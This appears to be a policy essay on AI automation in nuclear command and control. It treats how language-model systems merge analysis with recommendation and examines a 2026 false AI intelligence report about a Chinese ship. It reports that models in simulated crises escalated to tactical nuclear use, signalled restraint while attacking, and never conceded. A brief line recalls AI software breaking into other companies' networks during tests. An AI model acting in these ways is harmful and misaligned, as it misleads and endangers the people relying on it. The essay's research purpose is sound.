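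The wording supports the Institute's view that delegation is new, at least on paper. An automatic strike carries out Kim's decision, while delegation lets somebody else decide. North Korea may now have both arrangements. When South Korean intelligence described an automatic clause in May 2026, Fox News reported it as an update, but the quoted text is nearly the same as the 2022 law. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that North Korea published the new constitution itself only in November.

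The law's conditions also require judgment. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the events that permit nuclear use, which include actual or imminent attacks on important strategic targets. Someone has to decide what counts as imminent, and whether a strike on one radar station puts the command system in danger.

### When a report becomes a decision

Suppose that in the imaginary state with the profile 7-5-3-2, the head of state signs a standing order that launch crews must fire if the warning centre reports an attack by more than 100 missiles and nobody can reach the head of state within ten minutes. A year later, the government installs better software, which sends out its assessment at once and informs the centre's commander afterwards.

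The new software follows the standard advice by raising information analysis from level 5 to level 7 and leaving the other levels unchanged. But when the head of state is out of reach, the software's report starts the ten minutes, and the crews fire unless somebody intervenes. Automating the report that triggers the standing order therefore puts decision selection effectively at level 6 in this situation, though nobody set out to automate the decision.

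Technical choices about analysis can then determine whether the state goes to war. For example, a programmer who may know nothing about the standing order could change how the software counts decoys, so that an attack that used to register as 90 missiles registers as 110.

The choice of data can also shape a decision in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. There is no sign that any launch order depended on VRYAN, but if one had, the officials who chose its data would have helped to make the decision.

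The effect is easy to write as a formula. Let f be the chance that the analysis labels a harmless event as an attack, and r the chance that the people who receive this false report refuse to act on it. Then, for each harmless event,

chance of a mistaken launch = f × (1 − r)

If nobody can refuse, r is zero, and the error rate of the analysis is also the error rate of the decision.

### Always and never

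Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement usually make the other harder to meet. Locks, codes and centralized command reduce the chance of an unauthorized launch, but they may allow an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders or cutting their communications. Delegated command survives such an attack better, but it gives more people the power to make a terrible mistake.

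The crew's freedom affects both requirements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software recognizes 99% of real attacks and labels one harmless event in 1,000 as an attack. A crew drilled to obey refuses to act on 10% of false reports and 1% of true ones, while a crew free to use its judgment refuses to act on 90% of false reports and 20% of true ones.

| Who acts on the report | Chance of retaliation after a real attack | Chance of a launch after a harmless event |
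|---|---|---|
| A machine with no crew | 99% | 10 in 10,000 |
| A crew drilled to obey | 98% | 9 in 10,000 |
| A crew free to judge | 79% | 1 in 10,000 |

The drilled crew performs almost exactly like the machine, so the uncertainty about Perimeter's crew matters a great deal, and knowing that a person was in the bunker isn't enough. A crew that is free to judge makes a mistaken launch ten times less likely, but a government that fears a surprise attack may find a 79% chance of retaliation too low to deter one.

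How much a government needs to worry about that depends on its forces. Lin argues that nobody can assess the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's nuclear posture, which includes its weapons, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. In Lin's example, a state keeps missiles in silos and may therefore launch on warning. If the state gave up those missiles, an error in the same warning software would be less dangerous.

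The same principle applies to rules made in advance. A British submarine commander can take a long time to check whether the government has survived, because an enemy is unlikely to find the submarine. North Korea has a smaller and more exposed force and a single leader, Kim Jong Un, whom its enemies have practised killing. Kim would therefore gain more from a rule ordering an immediate strike, but it would leave less time to discover an error.

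Domestic politics also affects the choice. In its 2022 analysis, 38 North explained that a formal line of nuclear succession would create a rival to Kim, and that Kim has replaced senior officers so often that he seems not to trust them much. An automatic rule lets him promise retaliation without sharing power. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that a regime that fears a coup may automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. The four-stage model's criteria don't account for this reason for automating.

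### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an enemy. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring retaliation. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether handing the launch to a machine would have the same effect.

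They ran three survey experiments in Britain, on 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the next, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some participants read that people kept control of the launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the use of strike aircraft. The members of Parliament read both nuclear versions, in random order.

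In the first survey, the explicit nuclear threats raised the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35% to 56%, and support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. Automation made the threat more believable, as people who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Strong opposition to crossing Putin's line was 20% with the automated threat and 10.9% without it. People also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with the automated system.

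People in that survey were told explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the second survey, which left this out, the automated threat was still more believable, but its extra effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

Automation had less effect on how the members of Parliament judged the risk. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, which is practically no difference, and they did not see a significantly greater risk of accidents. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates for an automated threat, or thought that it would make a retreat easier to explain to voters.

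The results show some temptation to automate, mostly in circumstances that favour it. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would often be unsure and could suspect a bluff. Secret arrangements also cannot frighten anyone. Eisenhower's instructions did not come to light until the 1980s, and the Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they consider the incentives for it somewhat limited, given the politicians' answers.

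The study is still a problem for the standard advice to keep a person in charge of the decision. That advice assumes the designer wants to avoid errors. A leader who wants an enemy to fear a launch that nobody can stop may see that person as the weak point.

### The rule-maker as the model's human

A defender of the four-stage model can answer that a decision made in advance is still a human decision. Eisenhower chose a response, and no computer suggested it, so decision selection was at level 1. The commander who later confirmed an attack was supplying information for a choice the president had already made. On this view, the model has the right stages and only needs to allow them in a different order.

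The reply has merit because people can decide more carefully when they decide early. Lin considers an AI application less risky when people have enough time to review its output, and contrasts targets selected before a war with targets selected during one. Eisenhower and his officials spent more than a year revising the wording of the instructions, whereas a president deciding whether to launch on warning would have a few minutes.

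But people who write rules in advance can account only for the circumstances they think of. Eisenhower's instructions treated the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy, "Sino-Soviet forces". By October 1968 the two countries were hostile to each other, and they fought on their border a few months later. Yet declassified White House notes from October 1968 show that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing instructions still called for a full nuclear response against both countries, even if only one had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against only one of them, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

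The condition that a leader is out of reach can also be met when the leader is alive and no foreign country has attacked. In August 1991, for example, the organizers of a coup cut the telephone lines to Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea. Perimeter also required a nuclear explosion, which made a mistake much less likely. But neither condition would have shown who was responsible for the explosion, which might have been an accident with a Soviet weapon.

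Johnson could correct the 1968 instructions because he was alive and somebody had reread them. A rule for a dead or missing leader applies only when that leader can no longer correct it. The defence therefore relies on a human who lacks situation awareness, one of the model's own criteria, when the decision takes effect.

The person on duty is then the only one who can notice that the rule does not fit. Horowitz and colleagues note that systems built on if-then rules often do badly in new situations because they can only follow the rules they have. A person told only to check the conditions has the same limitation. A rule about satellite signals might not include Petrov's reason for doubting the 1983 alarm, which was the small number of missiles.

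Governments can write rules that leave room for such doubts. The authority Eisenhower delegated was to lapse when communications returned, and some prime ministers may have told their submarine commanders to use their own judgment. Each of these provisions makes retaliation a little less certain. To record them, an analyst would have to list each standing order beside the automation profile, with its date, the person who judges whether its conditions have been met, and whether that person may refuse to carry it out.

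## Language-model systems that analyse and recommend at once

An analyst who knows about a standing order can still distinguish the report that triggers it from the decision it puts into effect. This is harder with a large language model, because a single reply may give facts, interpret them and propose a response. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. Officers can connect it to their documents and question it in ordinary language.

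### One request, step by step

Suppose the imaginary state with the profile 7-5-3-2 connects a language-model system to its archive of intelligence reports. During a crisis, a rival's mobile missile launchers leave their bases, and a commander types, "What is the rival doing with its launchers, and how should we respond?"

The system begins with a search. In a common design, search software has already split the reports into short passages and given each one a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The software converts the question into a list in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists, perhaps 20 out of many thousands, and the commander will probably never see the others.

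The model then receives the 20 passages, the question and any instructions from the developers. It produces its reply a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on this input and the reply so far. The result might be: "Eleven launchers have left two bases since Monday, and fuel trucks followed six of them. This fits preparation for a launch better than an exercise. The bomber force should disperse tonight."

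The first sentence reports selected data, the second gives an interpretation of them and the third recommends an action. A single paragraph therefore covers three of the model's four stages. If the system can also operate other programs, known as tools, it may go on to carry out the fourth.

| Step | Stage |
|---|---|
| Retrieve some reports and leave out others | Information acquisition |
| Summarize the retrieved reports | Information analysis, though leaving out details is also a kind of filtering |
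| Infer the rival's intent | Information analysis |
| Put the possibilities in order | Information analysis for explanations, decision selection for responses |
| Suggest a next step | Decision selection |
| Request a new satellite image | Action implementation, then information acquisition when the image arrives |
| Send a task to another office | Action implementation |

### The case against an "analysis only" label

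An automation profile assumes that the stages are separable. But in a language-model system, one process produces the summary, the inference and the suggestion. So it seems a government can't keep recommendations out by labelling the system "analysis only".

The conclusion does not follow from those premises alone. A pocket calculator adds and multiplies on the same chip, and nobody has trouble keeping the two operations apart. A designer can also make a language model stop before it reaches the recommendation. Let x be the question and the retrieved passages, a the analysis and r the recommendation that comes after it. Then

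P(a, r | x) = P(a | x) × P(r | x, a)

The probability of the whole reply is the probability of the analysis multiplied by the probability of the recommendation given that analysis. Stopping the model after the analysis removes the second factor and leaves the first unchanged.

Removing the recommendation from a model's output may not fully separate analysis from recommendation. Many current models write working notes before the visible reply, and a recommendation in those notes can influence how the model words the analysis. Even without such notes, the analysis may make one response so obvious that omitting the explicit recommendation changes little.

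The argument therefore also needs the premise that the remaining text still largely conveys a recommendation. Researchers could test this by giving officers only the analysis and asking them to guess what the system would have recommended. If they nearly always guessed correctly, the label would have excluded the explicit recommendation but very little of the information it conveys.

### Three instructions to the same system

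How far the premise holds depends on the request. Suppose the commander's system receives three instructions in turn, with the archive and model unchanged.

| Instruction | Possible reply | Apparent level of decision selection |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize" | Eleven launchers have left two bases, and fuel trucks followed six of them | 1 |
| "Assess intent" | The rival is probably preparing to launch within hours | 1 |
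| "What should we do?" | Disperse the bomber force tonight | 4 |

The choice of reports in a summary can settle a decision even if every sentence is true, so even "summarize", the instruction that looks safest, carries risk. Suppose the archive holds ten relevant reports. Five are alarming, and each is twice as likely to appear if the rival is preparing an attack as if it is not. The other five are reassuring, and each is half as likely to appear if the rival is preparing an attack as if it is not. The commander starts with a 10% estimate of an attack, or odds of 1 to 9. Each alarming report doubles the odds, and each reassuring one halves them.

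| Reports in the summary | Commander's estimate of an attack |
|---|---|
| All ten | 10% |
| Three alarming, two reassuring | 18% |
| Four alarming, one reassuring | 47% |
| Five alarming, none reassuring | 78% |

The numbers are invented, and they depend on the reports being independent and the commander believing the summary is a fair sample. If the commander had already planned to raise the alert at 40%, a search that returned four alarming reports and one reassuring one would have led the commander to raise it, even though nobody had asked for a recommendation.

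The request "Assess intent" produces an answer closer to a recommendation. The system offers one interpretation, which corresponds to level 4 for information analysis. An assessment that a rival will launch "within hours" leaves few sensible responses. When asked "What should we do?", the system suggests a single option, which is explicitly level 4 for decision selection.

Conventional software can also influence a choice, as when a radar count of 200 missiles makes some responses much more likely than others. But engineers can test a fixed counting rule before a crisis, while the passages a language-model system selects vary with the wording of the question. The system may retrieve different passages about the same launchers if asked "Are they preparing to fire?" rather than "Is this an exercise?"

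The larger difference is that a language model's level can change more easily. Moving a conventional planning tool from level 1 to level 4 of decision selection takes new software, which gives officials a chance to object, while the system in the example makes the same move in response to one question. An analyst could write a profile for each permitted instruction, or rate the system by the highest level that any user can reach. The second method is more cautious and would give most general-purpose chatbots at least a 4 for decision selection, regardless of how the contract describes them.

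This blurring of stages is a different problem from opacity, the inability to tell why a model produced a particular output. Engineers might one day be able to trace every word of a reply to its causes, but the reply could still mix analysis and recommendation in the same paragraph. An image classifier can be completely opaque even though it only labels pictures.

Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency of the user. A sceptical commander might reject the advice to disperse the bombers but still know only what was in the 20 retrieved passages. Training can make officers more critical of advice, but it can't show them the reports that the search left out.

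### Staff officers and restricted outputs

Human advisers have always framed choices for their leaders. Henry Kissinger described in his memoirs how officials could offer a president nuclear war, surrender or the existing policy, which left only one real option. Older decision aids also framed choices by ranking or omitting options. If analysis and recommendation were never fully separate, critics of the "analysis only" label may be holding language models to a standard that no human staff has met.

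Influence on a choice is nothing new, as the objection says, but organizations have ways to limit it when people do the analysis. American intelligence agencies have long told their analysts to inform policy without recommending it, and military staffs usually give intelligence and operations to different officers, who have different superiors and can contradict each other in front of the commander. Hart and Goldwater's advice to keep missile warning apart from the management of the response followed the same principle. If separate offices put their questions to the same language-model system, they may lose much of the benefit of being separate.

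Designers can also separate analysis from recommendation in the software. They could replace free text with a form that has fields for the number of launchers, their location, the time and the source, but no field for advice. Such a form leaves little room for a recommendation, especially if it lists every relevant report instead of a selection. But it also removes much of the reason for using a language model, which is the model's ability to answer questions nobody foresaw. If the form included the probability of an attack, that number could still trigger a standing order.

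Another method is to use separate programs to retrieve reports, summarize them and propose options. Officials can then inspect what each program passes to the next, and can remove the one that proposes options. If all three use the same underlying model, however, they may share its errors.

Action implementation is the easiest stage to separate, because a system with no connection to an outside network or command channel can't send anything through one. The surrounding software has to enforce this limit, since an instruction to the model may fail. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests.

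The objections therefore defeat the strongest version of the argument. A language-model system can have separate levels of automation for each stage if its designers restrict what it may retrieve, write and operate. A label or a line in the instructions does not impose these restrictions. The boundary between analysis and decision selection is the hardest to enforce because both consist of text.

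### Comparisons of analysis and recommendation

Tao's experiment combined assessment with advice, and few other studies compare a system that only analyses with one that also recommends. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI support for data analysis. They found that many systems did the entire analysis and users could only accept or reject a recommendation, which corresponds to levels 4 and 5. Even among studies at level 4, results conflicted on whether experts showed automation bias. Such research can't show whether people would have done better without the recommendation.

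Airline pilots who cannot land at their destination have to choose another airport, and the hard part is collecting and combining the relevant information. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes a study that compared a system that recommended an airport with one that kept a table of information up to date and highlighted possible problems at each airport. In the four-stage model, the first system automated decision selection, while the second mainly automated analysis.

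Pilots accepted the table more readily than a recommendation, over-relied on it less often, and took about as long to decide. They decided fastest when they had both, apparently because they could fit the recommendation into reasoning they had already begun. These results, which come from a system that was not a language model, support the standard advice to be more cautious about automating decisions than analysis, but they also suggest that a recommendation does less harm if it arrives after the evidence.

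Zhang and Reicherts also describe an experiment in which participants used language models to choose investment funds for an imaginary client. One version recommended funds. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then gave feedback on them. People who received feedback built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, though participants were evenly split on which version they preferred. Both versions went beyond analysis, since feedback on a plan is also advice about the decision.

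In the newest large experiment, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) tested how workflow design changes what people do with AI. The 800 online participants had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food aid. They represented a relief organization that needed access to a refugee camp, and had to find the important points in 15 documents with incomplete and conflicting claims. They then answered questions about both sides' aims and limits, proposed a deal and listed its risks.

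One group had only the documents and a notepad, and another also had a chatbot. A third received a completed AI analysis, organised by a framework that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with an empty version of the same framework and filled it in through conversation with the AI. The main measure was coverage, the average share of the relevant points that a participant's answers included.

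| Comparison | Difference in coverage |
|---|---|
| All three AI groups against no AI | +3.65 percentage points |
| Both framework groups against the chatbot | +2.36 points |
| Empty framework against completed analysis | +3.19 points, not statistically significant |

The AI groups were better at covering the issues that a deal had to settle, but no better at identifying the risks of the deal they proposed. Participants rarely asked the AI to check its own claims. Of 2,992 messages to the assistant, 72 asked it to verify, correct, defend or support something, and those came from 52 of the 481 people who used it.

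The experiment was carefully designed, but it blurred analysis and recommendation rather than comparing them, because the completed "analysis" included a workable deal. The stage of automation also depended on the interface. All three AI groups could chat with the same model, but among participants who did, the share who asked for help with strategy or a proposal was 11.8 percentage points higher in the framework groups than in the chatbot group.

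Ma and colleagues did not recruit professional negotiators. Fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study were in the final sample, and completion rates differed between groups, so the final groups may not have been fully comparable. The researchers also did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the study can't show which workflow best helps people notice false ones.

### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

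A case from 2026 shows how an error in analysis can set military forces in motion. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

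CNN's account relies on four unnamed people who knew of the episode. The fullest summary is Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

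Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the report's familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

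CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is unknown. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the information about the manifest, responded to CNN's questions.

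The type of error is also unclear. The Maritime Executive describes a conclusion that the chatbot made up, while Schuler writes only that it identified the cargo incorrectly. An invented cargo would call for different precautions than a misread manifest entry. Nobody can know how China would have reacted to a boarding, though one of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

The incident was not part of nuclear command, because no one considered using nuclear weapons. Nuclear parts were the supposed cargo. The incident is also imperfect evidence that the stages blur, because the chatbot does not recommend an interception in any of these accounts. As far as the public knows, the system retrieved and analysed information, and people chose the response. A strict "analysis only" rule might have permitted everything the analyst did.

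That makes the case a useful test of the label. The sentence "this ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme" contains no advice, but during a war over Iran it made one response seem urgent. The analyst's second use of AI, to format the report, fits none of the four stages well. It may have done as much harm as the first because it hid where the conclusion came from.

The human check worked, but only at the last moment. Biddle stresses that a person was directly supervising the model throughout. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them. Schuler adds that different organizations use different systems and safety procedures. Without a count of such errors, or of correct AI-assisted reports, nobody can tell how typical the episode was.

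### Epistemic capture

A week before CNN published its story, Shanahan (2026), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, told an audience in Washington that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, increase the familiar risk of automation bias and introduce a more insidious risk of "epistemic capture", where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Shanahan also argued that the most consequential risks may come less from AI having direct authority over nuclear weapons than from AI that changes the information around commanders, speeds up their decisions and shapes what they believe to be true.

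On a natural reading, epistemic capture means that people lose independent grounds for their beliefs. A commander with automation bias has another source available but does not consult it or gives it too little weight. A captured commander may check carefully and still be misled. The background briefing, the list of likely explanations and the answers to follow-up questions all come from the same system, so their agreement adds no evidence.

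The officials in the ship incident were not captured in this sense, because they could check the underlying intelligence and find the mistake. They might have been captured if the chatbot's description had been the only record of the manifest. Analysts can lose this access gradually, for example when an office stops reading original reports because the summaries are usually good.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could raise the risk of nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. An overwhelmed leader has a strong reason to ask for a summary, so information overload and dependence on one system may reinforce each other.

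It is uncertain how new epistemic capture is. Leaders have always depended on staff for most of what they know, and a closed circle of advisers can mislead a president without any software. A well-designed system could even widen a leader's view by finding reports that the staff had overlooked. Nobody can say how common the problem is without a way to measure it. One possibility is to ask commanders for the evidence behind an assessment and count how much of it reached them without passing through the system.

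### Language models in simulated crises

If a language-model system suggests responses in a crisis, any tendency to escalate matters. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models direct imaginary countries and found that all five sometimes escalated suddenly, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, then forecast what its opponent would do, then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint and still attack. The possible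 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited war. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made a concession or surrendered, even when losing. Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made an opponent back down. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

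The last result matters for launch on warning, where every decision has a deadline. A government that tested a model only in open-ended exercises might consider it cautious, then get very different advice in a crisis that allowed only ten minutes to decide. A real deadline would also put pressure on human leaders, and the games had no human players for comparison.

The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often such models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. Payne's scenarios started with a severe crisis between nuclear powers, and the rules offered many nuclear options. The models played leaders, who may bargain and bluff, not advisers. Nothing was at stake, and their training text contains a great deal of strategic theory and fiction in which nuclear crises escalate. Twenty-one games are also too few to compare the models in detail, and their developers have since released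 newer models.

In Payne's design, the same model assesses the crisis, makes a forecast and chooses an action in separate, consecutive steps. The games don't show whether dangerous choices came from alarming assessments or from a readiness to escalate whatever the assessment was. Researchers could test this by having one model choose on the basis of another's assessment. If the choices followed the assessments, a government would have as much reason to worry about a system that only assessed intent as about one that gave advice.

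### AI in and near nuclear command in late 2026

No public evidence places a language model in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and American officials have rejected the idea for years. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) quoted Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, as a strong supporter of military AI who made an exception for nuclear command. More recently, Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human, the president, will always decide whether to use the weapons, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*.

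Officials are more open to AI in the surrounding systems. An Air Force official in the same article thought that testing and oversight could reduce the risks of AI in NC3. Chris Adams of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, quoted on the technology site TechSpot, described NC3 as hundreds of systems whose data AI could quickly collate, interpret and present. These tasks are acquisition and analysis, but a system that interprets data for a leader can easily come close to assessing intent. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of US Strategic Command, wanted research into how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly and how its errors might spread.

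It is hard to establish how far any of this has gone. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as starting to "creep into" nuclear command and early warning. This is compatible with the low priority that Scharre and Depp described in War on the Rocks, if small uses are spreading without a large programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on an expert meeting that February, finds considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in NC3.

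AI is spreading much faster in conventional operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Schuler reports that it includes AI for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the steps that lead to a strike, and a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities more quickly. These systems concern Shanahan because they produce much of the information that surrounds a nuclear decision.

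Official programmes may not account for all use of language models. Staff who prepare nuclear assessments could use a chatbot, as the analyst in the ship incident did, without any change to NC3 equipment. A government that inspected only that equipment would not detect this use.

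## Frameworks built on interdependence and control loops

A government may also adopt such software openly. Suppose the imaginary state installs a language-model system in its warning centre. The system reads sensor messages and intelligence reports and drafts the assessment, including how confident the centre is that an attack is under way. The commander can edit the draft and must sign it before it goes to the head of state's advisers.

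The old software already gave the commander a single interpretation to approve, so information analysis stays at level 5 and the automation profile is still 7-5-3-2. But a fluent draft, based on reports that the commander may not have read, could change what the advisers believe. An analyst could record this change with any of three other frameworks that start from the relationships between people and machines.

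### The Defense Science Board's three views

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected "levels of autonomy" in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found the studies counter-productive. The task force thought designers who worked from levels paid too much attention to the computer and too little to how the computer and its operator would work together. Levels also gave the false impression that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone might follow its route automatically while a person controls its camera, which puts it at two levels at once.

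The task force put some of the blame on later readers. It said Sheridan had meant his scale as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment, but planners had turned it into a roadmap for building more autonomous vehicles. Sheridan seems to agree. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article about self-driving cars in Communications of the ACM, says he explained that he never intended levels to be "a prescription for designing automation".

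This criticism applies most strongly to rating a whole vehicle with a single number, but even a profile records only the machine's share of each stage. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to examine who is responsible for what, how that changes during a mission, and what trade-offs a design involves.

The view of responsibilities covers three types of user: the operator of a vehicle and its sensors, the leader of a small team, and the mission commander. In the launch-on-warning example, these roughly correspond to the sensor crews, the warning centre's commander and the head of state. The crews confirm that their equipment works, and the commander decides how much confidence to state. The head of state's advisers have to find out what that confidence is based on. They used to be able to ask the officer who wrote the assessment why it said "probable" instead of "possible", but an officer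 who only approved the wording may not know. A Defense Science Board slide states more generally that as machines gain autonomy, "critical issues shift to relationships and coordination".

The mission view divides the work into a beginning, a middle and an end. Planning at the beginning includes deciding what authority to delegate and what limits to set, so standing orders belong here. In peacetime, the imaginary state would decide what the drafting system may read and whether any standing order may depend on its output. During a warning, when the commander has only minutes, the rules might require an officer to write down a confidence level before reading the draft. Afterwards, somebody has to withdraw any false assessment and make sure everyone who received it knows.

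The last view consists of five trade-offs. The entries below apply them to the drafting system and are only illustrations.

| Trade-off | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in expected cases, or resilience in unexpected ones | Accurate drafts about familiar events, such as a rival's test launch | A confident, wrong draft when a test scenario gets into the live system |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | A draft within seconds | Staff keep the first explanation after new data contradict it |
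| Centralized or distributed work | Every post has the same text | Posts lose time reconciling it with their own displays |
| Local or global view | One picture from all the sensors | Too much material to check in the time available |
| Short-term or long-term goals | The commander meets the deadline | Each office assumes that another has checked the draft |

The task force based these trade-offs partly on experience with drones. For example, the Predator collected so much more data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. A drafting system that reads ten times as many reports as the people it replaced could similarly burden whoever checks its work.

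The framework is more a list of topics than a method. Two analysts could fill in the table differently, and the framework gives no way to decide which of them was right. The task force wrote it for unmanned vehicles and offered it only as a candidate for others to refine. The task force also wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and it reassured readers that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, which would be true even if a commander signed every draft unread. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated the recommendation to adopt the framework, so officials had at least noticed it.

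### Interdependence analysis

Coactive design is a more detailed method, developed for teams of people and robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) introduced it to a wider readership, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) set out the full procedure. Its developers object to treating work as a list of tasks to divide between people and machines, because such a list leaves out the coordination the work requires.

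Their central idea is interdependence, meaning the relationships people and machines use to manage what they need from one another in a joint activity. Some of these relationships are required. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around must also be able to tell the dog where to go, so meeting one need creates another. Other relationships are optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that a meeting is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle the optional kind.

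A design has to meet three requirements to support these relationships.

- Observability means that each member of the team can see and interpret the relevant parts of the others' status and of what they know about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that each member acts regularly enough for others to rely on it when they plan their own actions.
- Directability means that members can influence one another's behaviour, through orders or through milder means such as suggestions and warnings.

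The drafting system would be observable if officers could see which reports it had used and which it had left out. It would be predictable if the same reports always produced the same stated confidence, which is hard to guarantee when the wording of a question affects what the system retrieves. It would be directable if an officer could tell it to disregard a faulty radar and it did so in every later draft.

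The analyst lists each task and the abilities it needs, then rates everyone who might perform or support it. A performer may be fully able, able but not fully reliable, able to do only part of the task, or unable. A supporter may provide essential help, improve reliability or efficiency, or be unable to help. A simplified table for the warning centre, without the ratings, might look like this.

| Task | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must be able to see |
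|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a sensor works | Crew at the sensor site | Warning officer, by telephone | Crew: its own equipment. Officer: which site sent each report |
| Draft the assessment | Drafting system; officers, more slowly | Officers, by correcting errors | System: the results of telephone checks. Officers: reports used and left out |
| Judge whether the attack is real | Commander | Officers at other posts | Commander: sensor data as well as the draft. Other posts: the basis for the judgment |
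| State a level of confidence | Commander | An officer who has not read the draft | Commander: how many separate sensors agree. Officer: the same sensor data |
| Withdraw a false assessment | Commander | Communications staff | Commander: who received it. Staff: who has acknowledged the withdrawal |

The first two rows show a gap that the profile omits. The drafting system cannot telephone a radar site, and it receives the crew's answer only if someone enters it. If the state let the system send its assessments automatically, it would also remove the officer who could have linked the crew's answer to the assessment.

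Johnson and colleagues met a similar problem in a 2013 robotics contest organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot, and one of the tasks was to pick up a hose. The researchers first recorded a successful series of movements and had the robot replay it. But the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. After many failures, they changed the software so that the operator could preview each step and alter, repeat or skip it. In the five hose runs of the contest, half of the 50 recorded sequences needed the operator's intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

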